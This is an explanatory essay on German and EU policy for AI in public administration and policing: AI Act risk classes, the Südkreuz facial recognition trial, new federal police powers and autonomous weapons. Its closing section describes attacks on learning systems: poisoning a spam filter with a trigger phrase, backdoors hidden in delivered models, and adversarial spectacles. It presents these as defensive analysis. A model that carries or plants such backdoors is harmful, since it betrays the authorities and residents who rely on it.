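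The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has made risk categories binding on authorities and companies. People usually describe the Act as having four risk levels.

| Level | Example in a public authority | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring people's social behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result | Ban | 2 February 2025 |
| High risk | Assessing who is entitled to essential benefits | Duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight, among others | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
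| Transparency risk | A chatbot that answers residents' questions | People must learn that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No special duties | – |

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Authorities may have even longer to make systems they already use comply, because the original Act gave them until August 2030.

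The Act and the project group's scheme classify systems differently. For most public services, the Act lists high-risk uses, with exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks. The housing benefit system would probably be on the list, and the parking permit system would not. Under the group's rule, the town would have to consider how a wrong refusal could affect a resident, and might have to disclose the four items for both systems. A list is easier to apply, but it can miss harmful uses that lawmakers did not foresee.

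In other respects the Act goes further than the recommendations in Schröder and Röspel's reader. It requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most of the listed high-risk systems. It also settles part of the dispute about the highest risk class, though it bans particular practices rather than every system above a certain level of possible harm.

### What the federal government did

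In April 2020, Green members of parliament asked the government what it had done to classify the state's AI systems by risk. The government declined to comment because it neither acted on interim reports nor assessed them publicly. In 2022 it described a test phase for AI in the highest federal authorities, which was also supposed to produce suitable risk models. Anke Domscheit-Berg, who had chaired project group 2, later asked about the planned advisory centre for AI in the administration.

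In October 2025, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2025) complained for the Left Party in *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung* that ministries and federal agencies already used over 200 AI applications without applying the study commission's recommendations on risk classes. They had the impression that systematic risk assessment, protection against discrimination and evaluation were all missing. The party had made the same complaint before, citing over 100 applications in the version printed by the Deutscher Bundestag (2024).

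The Bundesregierung (2025) replied on 21 November that each authority examines and classifies its own systems according to the AI Act's risk categories. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, runs a help desk for this, and the advisory centre answers legal questions. Anyone can look up a system's class in an online register called MaKI (*Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten*).

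The Left was therefore right about the model, since five years after the report the government still had no risk classes of its own for the state and relied on the EU's. But it was not true that nobody classified the systems. The figure of 200 is also a poor measure of the danger, because it counts a translation tool the same as a system that assesses asylum seekers. It would be more useful to know how many of the 200 are high-risk and what the authorities changed after assessing them.

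The government followed other recommendations more closely, whether or not it had the group in mind:

- **Exchange of experience:** MaKI lets authorities find and reuse each other's systems. Five federal states and some municipalities have tested it.
- **Training:** the federal academy for public administration offers courses on AI for different kinds of jobs.
- **Guidance:** the government published guidelines for AI in the federal administration in March 2025.
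- **Advice:** the draft budget for 2026 set aside 2.4 million euros for the advisory centre. The budget calls it an advisory and evaluation centre, but evaluation is not among the tasks that the government listed for it.

MaKI is incomplete. Authorities can leave systems out for reasons of security or secrecy, and the government considered a full list impossible because ordinary software, such as firewalls and word processors, increasingly contains AI. In 2020 an authority could still treat AI as a separate purchase, but now an update to software it already uses may add AI. This makes it hard to apply the group's rule that every learning system needs a risk class.

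The government referred to its existing rules for entries in MaKI when asked whether it planned a complete and mandatory register. In March 2026 it presented a bill to implement the AI Act. In a statement to the Bundestag, Sombetzki (2026) criticised the bill for not creating a national register that would show people where the state uses AI and how it protects their rights.

The Greens also called for a mandatory register in a motion, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's committee report on it, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (2026). On 10 June, the digital committee recommended rejecting both this motion and the Left's motion on AI risks, with the same majority. The Left abstained on the Greens' motion because the Greens had already put most of their demands into a newer text.

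## Policing, defence and IT security

The chapter's ideas on transparency and objection are hardest to apply in the third working group's field. Travellers usually don't know whether a police camera has compared their faces with a list, and the police have good reasons to keep some of their methods secret. People who apply for housing benefit, by contrast, know that an authority is handling their case, and under project group 2's proposal they could ask for a person to decide it.

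The members agreed on some principles for internal security. Authorities should weigh the gain in security against the intrusion into fundamental rights. Their AI systems must not discriminate, and the way a system reaches its results must be strictly traceable. Each system should have a risk class where possible. They also called for a public debate and more investment.

Such principles do not settle the difficult cases. Almost everyone would weigh the search for an abducted child differently from the search for a bicycle thief, but commission members can agree on that and still disagree about most cases in between. It is unclear what the Left Party or any other dissenters wrote about policing in 2020.

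The group's chair later took a clearer position. *Anonymität erhalten*, a March 2024 motion by Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, called for a ban on biometric facial recognition in public spaces. It responded to the EU's AI Act, so it is not a reliable guide to what the Left wrote four years earlier.

### The trial at Berlin Südkreuz

Weighing security against rights requires knowing roughly how much security a system provides. The best-known German evidence comes from Südkreuz, a Berlin railway station where the federal police tested facial recognition from August 2017 to July 2018. Software from three manufacturers used the station's existing cameras to compare faces in marked areas with photos of 275 volunteers, according to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag's *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung* (2018). The products were BioSurveillance from the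 Spanish company Herta Security, Morpho Video Investigator from the French group Idemia, and AnyVision from an Israeli company of the same name. The volunteers carried transponders, so the police knew when the software had missed one.

In October 2018 the interior ministry announced that the software had recognised volunteers in over 80 percent of their passes (the hit rate) and had mistaken less than 0.1 percent of other people for a volunteer (the false alarm rate). It added that combining systems could reduce the false alarm rate to 0.00018 percent.

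The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, accused the authorities of embellishing the results. It pointed out that the best single system had an average hit rate of only 68.5 percent in the first half of the trial, and that the three systems together had a false alarm rate of 0.67 percent.

These figures differ so much partly because there are two ways to combine the systems. If an alarm from any of the three counts, the police find more of the people they are looking for but also get the false alarms of all three. If all three have to agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the police miss anyone whom even one system fails to recognise. The police cannot have the highest hit rate and the lowest false alarm rate together, so a press release that gives the best figure for each makes the technology look better than it is.

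About 90,000 travellers used Südkreuz each day, according to the club. The table applies the trial's rates to this number and to 500,000 travellers a day, roughly the number at Hamburg's main station.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day at Südkreuz | False alarms a day with 500,000 travellers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (the ministry's upper limit) | 90 | 500 |
| 0.67 percent (the three systems together) | 603 | 3,350 |
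| 0.00018 percent (the ministry's best combination) | 0.16 | 0.9 |

Suppose five wanted people walk through Südkreuz in a day. With a hit rate of 80 percent, the software finds four of them. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it also flags 90 people who are not wanted. Only about 4 percent of the alarms are right because innocent travellers far outnumber wanted ones.

The length of the list matters too, because each additional photo creates another chance of a false match. If false alarms grow in proportion to the list, 2,750 photos would produce 900 a day at Südkreuz, while a list of three people would produce about one. The trial is therefore a stronger argument against searching for everyone with an open arrest warrant than against searching for a few people in an emergency.

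The volunteers may also have been easier to recognise than real suspects. The police used high-quality photos in the test, according to the news report *Germany extends facial recognition test at rail station* (2017), but they often have only a blurred picture of a suspect. FIfF, an association of computer scientists, said that an earlier police test at Mainz station had failed largely because people did not look towards the cameras. Someone on the run has a reason to look away that volunteers lack.

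Other critics objected to the test itself. Endstation, a campaign against the test, called it illegal in its statement *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018) because the police knew of no actual danger at the station that could justify it. It also argued that the authorities had wanted facial recognition from the start. The interior minister did extend the test in December 2017, before its first six months were over, and praised its results.

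An average false alarm rate can also hide discrimination. In December 2019 the US standards institute NIST reported that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some ethnic groups as for others. If false match rates differed that much at Südkreuz, most of the 90 people officers stopped could belong to a small minority of travellers.

### The new powers of the federal police

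For years the trial had no direct legal consequence. In July 2026 the Bundestag's interior committee added two sections on AI to a bill for a new Federal Police Act (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses*, 2026). The sections apply to the federal police's area of responsibility, which includes railway stations.

| | Section 31a | Section 31b |
|---|---|---|
| What the software looks for | Movements and locations that suggest a crime or a helpless person; weapons, knives and other dangerous objects | Particular people, by their biometric data |
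| Approval | The section requires no court order | A court order for up to 72 hours, which the court can extend; in urgent cases senior police can act first, but the order lapses unless a court confirms it within 24 hours |
| Human check | Officers check immediately whether there is a danger | Two officers trained in the risks of AI check each match separately; one is enough in urgent cases |
| Main limit | No biometric identification to detect patterns | No access to stored recordings |

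The list for live facial recognition may include people who pose an urgent danger to someone's life or to the security of the state, people likely to commit terrorist offences, victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people in serious danger. Being wanted by the police for a past crime is not enough to put someone on the list. This should keep it short, which, judging by the Südkreuz figures, is the most effective way to limit false alarms.

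The police must also record the number of false positives, and a scientific institution will help them evaluate both sections. The evaluation covers effectiveness and the effects on fundamental rights, much as project group 2 wanted for every system. But the evaluation period starts only two years after a system goes into operation, and neither section sets a minimum hit rate.

The requirement for two officers is a sensible response to the group's worry that people simply follow the machine. It works only if the second officer doesn't know what the first decided and both have time to look properly. This is realistic with one alarm a day, but with 603 it would occupy much of a station's staff.

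The Bundestag passed the bill on 10 July, two days after the date of the committee's text. It passed with the votes of the CDU/CSU and SPD coalition, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). In committee, the Greens and the Left had voted against the bill and the AfD had abstained. The Bundestag had to vote again because of a mishap in the July vote. On 25 September it reached the necessary absolute majority and the Bundesrat agreed, according to Abendzeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

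Section 31a has fewer safeguards than section 31b, presumably because it does not identify anyone by name, but it could affect more people. In *Einer Demokratie unwürdig*, a commentary for the website netzpolitik.org, Schwarzbeck (2026) writes that only Mannheim had automated video surveillance of public spaces until 2025. Frankfurt and Hamburg followed within a few months, and Berlin was preparing to. Schwarzbeck objects that such systems put everyone under general suspicion by assessing all behaviour.

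Software assesses everyone's behaviour, as an officer watching a screen does, but it does so on every camera at once and without getting tired. The objection to this is most convincing where the pattern is vague. A raised knife is fairly clear, but "locations that suggest a crime" could easily cover a homeless person who spends the whole day in a corner of the station, and a ban on biometric identification does not protect him from being flagged.

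### Searching the internet for faces

The government's separate package of bills goes further. It would let police search the internet for faces and link large amounts of data for analysis, and would give the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees new search powers. Baack (2026) reported in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* that opponents had collected over 167,000 signatures by the bills' first reading in July 2026. According to Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, experts told the Bundestag at a hearing on 21 September that the bills were unconstitutional.

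In the Left's motion against the package, *Nein zu biometrischen Massenerkennungssystemen*, Bünger, Vogtschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue that an internet search affects everyone who appears in a photo online, whether or not they have anything to do with a crime. They also object that police could use it to "clarify the facts" of a case, which could make it a standard tool. A narrower list of crimes would address only the second objection.

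Supporters can argue that investigators already look through social media by hand, and that a search engine for faces would help them identify, for example, a man in a video of child abuse. This is a strong argument for using the tool to investigate serious crimes, but a weaker one for the wording that the Left criticises.

Data analysis raises a different problem because it can connect witnesses, victims and passers-by whose details the police collected for other reasons. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down rules in Hesse and Hamburg because they allowed such analysis too broadly. The court still permitted it, under conditions that become stricter the more the analysis reveals about people.

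### What the AI Act permits

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned police from identifying people remotely and in real time by their biometric data in public spaces, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes.

Member states must pass their own law to use the exceptions, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. Section 31b follows this model but is narrower in one respect, because it leaves out most searches for suspects in past crimes. Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues complained in their March 2026 motion, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, that the Act contains no clear ban on remote biometric identification. They are right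 that the exceptions are considerable, but the Act also lets countries adopt stricter rules, and Germany chose not to ban the practice.

The rules for searching recordings afterwards are looser. A more important ban for internet searches is the one on using AI to build or expand a facial recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or surveillance cameras. The computer scientist Dirk Lewandowski concluded in a 2025 opinion for AlgorithmWatch that searching the internet for a face is not practicable without such a database. The software would otherwise have to fetch and analyse billions of pictures again for every search. If he is right, the government has to explain where a lawful database would come from.

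### Predictive policing and border robots

Predictive policing uses past crimes to estimate where the next ones will happen. German police forces have used it mainly against burglary. Precobs, a program that Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg tried, relied on the observation that professional burglars often return to a neighbourhood within days. If a break-in at a flat looked professional, the program could mark the surrounding streets for the following week, and the police would send more patrols.

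The Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated the trial in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, which ran from late 2015 to spring 2016. It found that any reduction in burglaries was probably moderate and hard to prove. Burglary figures fluctuate anyway, and when no burglary happens on a marked street, either the patrol prevented one or the forecast was wrong. Baden-Württemberg stopped using the program in 2019.

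Forecasts about places are less intrusive than forecasts about people, but they can still lead to discrimination. If the police patrol one district more than others, they record more drug offences there, and a system that learns from these records sends them back. Burglary records are less prone to this distortion because victims usually report burglaries wherever they live.

According to a later Bundestag parliamentary question, the federal government said in 2018 that federal authorities did not use predictive policing software. The AI Act now bans systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, but it does not ban forecasts of where crimes will happen.

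The EU project Roborder (2017 to 2021) developed a system of drones, boats and ground vehicles to patrol Europe's borders partly autonomously and report suspicious activity. The EU paid about eight million euros for it. The partners' demonstrations could show whether the vehicles worked together. Judging whether such a system is proportionate would also require knowing how often it mistakes a fishing boat for smugglers, and what border guards do when it finds people in distress. The system could save lives at sea if it alerts rescuers, or help guards turn people back before they can apply for asylum.

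### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military purposes, so limits on autonomous weapons have to come from elsewhere. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision on the individual target. For example, a drone is a lethal autonomous weapon if it searches an area for an hour and attacks whatever its software classifies as a soldier, but not if an operator steers it into a tank.

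The project group agreed on the international *Ächtung* of these weapons but not on whether negotiations should aim at a ban. *Ächtung* means condemning a weapon so that states that use it lose standing, and can be done through a political declaration. A ban (*Verbot*) is a rule of international law, usually in a treaty, that prohibits states from developing or using the weapons.

The difference is easy to miss in the English executive summary, which recommends a worldwide "ban", probably as a translation of *Ächtung*. According to Schröder and Röspel, Schröder rated the demand for a ban on autonomous weapons as met in his table of trade union demands, which is generous given the disagreement in the project group.

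Germany's governing parties had promised in their 2018 coalition agreement to work for a worldwide *Ächtung* (outlawing or condemnation) of autonomous weapons. In 2017, Germany and France had proposed a political declaration at the United Nations, to be followed by a code of conduct, as a way to get some agreement from countries that rejected a treaty.

In the international debate, supporters of a ban argue that a declaration is not binding and that governments will ignore it once a war begins. They point to the treaty on anti-personnel mines, which changed the behaviour of many armies even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. They also want a ban in place before armies depend on the weapons.

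Opponents of aiming for a ban reply that the UN talks in Geneva require consensus, so an ambitious goal lets a single military power block any agreement. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance, because a software update can make a remotely controlled drone autonomous overnight. Some add that precise autonomous weapons might harm fewer civilians, or that a country without them could not defend itself against a country that has them.

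The argument about verification is the hardest to answer, but a declaration would be just as hard to verify as a ban, so the argument weakens the case for a ban less than it may seem. The argument about consensus has become somewhat less convincing, since states have made little progress on modest goals too.

In 2022 Germany and several other European countries supported a compromise that would prohibit autonomous weapons outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly backed further talks in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. Russia voted against, and the United States joined the opponents a year later. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group in Geneva worked on a draft text without deciding whether it should become a treaty. Its mandate ran until the review conference scheduled for November 2026, and the states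 went into that conference without having settled the question that had divided the project group.

### Attacks on learning systems

For IT security, the group proposed mapping and categorising the ways attackers can target learning systems. Programmers can usually fix a weakness in ordinary software by repairing the faulty code, but attackers can mislead a learning system even when its code contains no mistakes.

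An attacker could exploit a town hall's spam filter that keeps learning from its users' corrections. The attacker takes over some staff accounts and marks 200 harmless emails as wanted, all with "Bulletin 7731" in the footer. The filter learns to treat this phrase as a sign that an email is wanted. Months later the attacker sends malware with the same footer, and the filter lets it through.

Tampering is hard to detect in systems that people cannot interpret. If the filter consisted of written rules, an administrator could find the rule that admits "Bulletin 7731". In a neural network, the effect may be spread over millions of numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Testing doesn't help much either. The filter may sort 99 percent of 10,000 normal emails correctly, just as it did before the tampering, because none of them contains the phrase.

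In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under common cryptographic assumptions, that a supplier can hide a backdoor in a model so that no practical amount of testing the model's answers will reveal it.

Other attacks change a model's input rather than the model itself. In 2016 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University printed patterned spectacle frames that made facial recognition software mistake the wearer for someone else. At a station, such frames could help a wanted person get past the cameras or direct officers to an innocent person. Attackers can also query a model repeatedly to find out whether a particular person's data was used in training, which would be serious for a system trained on police files.

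A map of these attacks helps an authority decide what to protect. To counter the spam attack, it should control who can correct the filter, and to counter the spectacles, it needs officers who look at the person as well as the screen. The American organisations MITRE and NIST have since published such catalogues, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand manipulated training data and deceptive inputs.

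The new Federal Police Act allows facial recognition systems only from providers in the EU or associated Schengen states. This makes suppliers easier to hold responsible, but a European company can also train its model on manipulated data. The police can detect later changes by comparing the model file with a copy stored at delivery. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the delivered model, so the police would also have to know how the supplier obtained and checked the training data.
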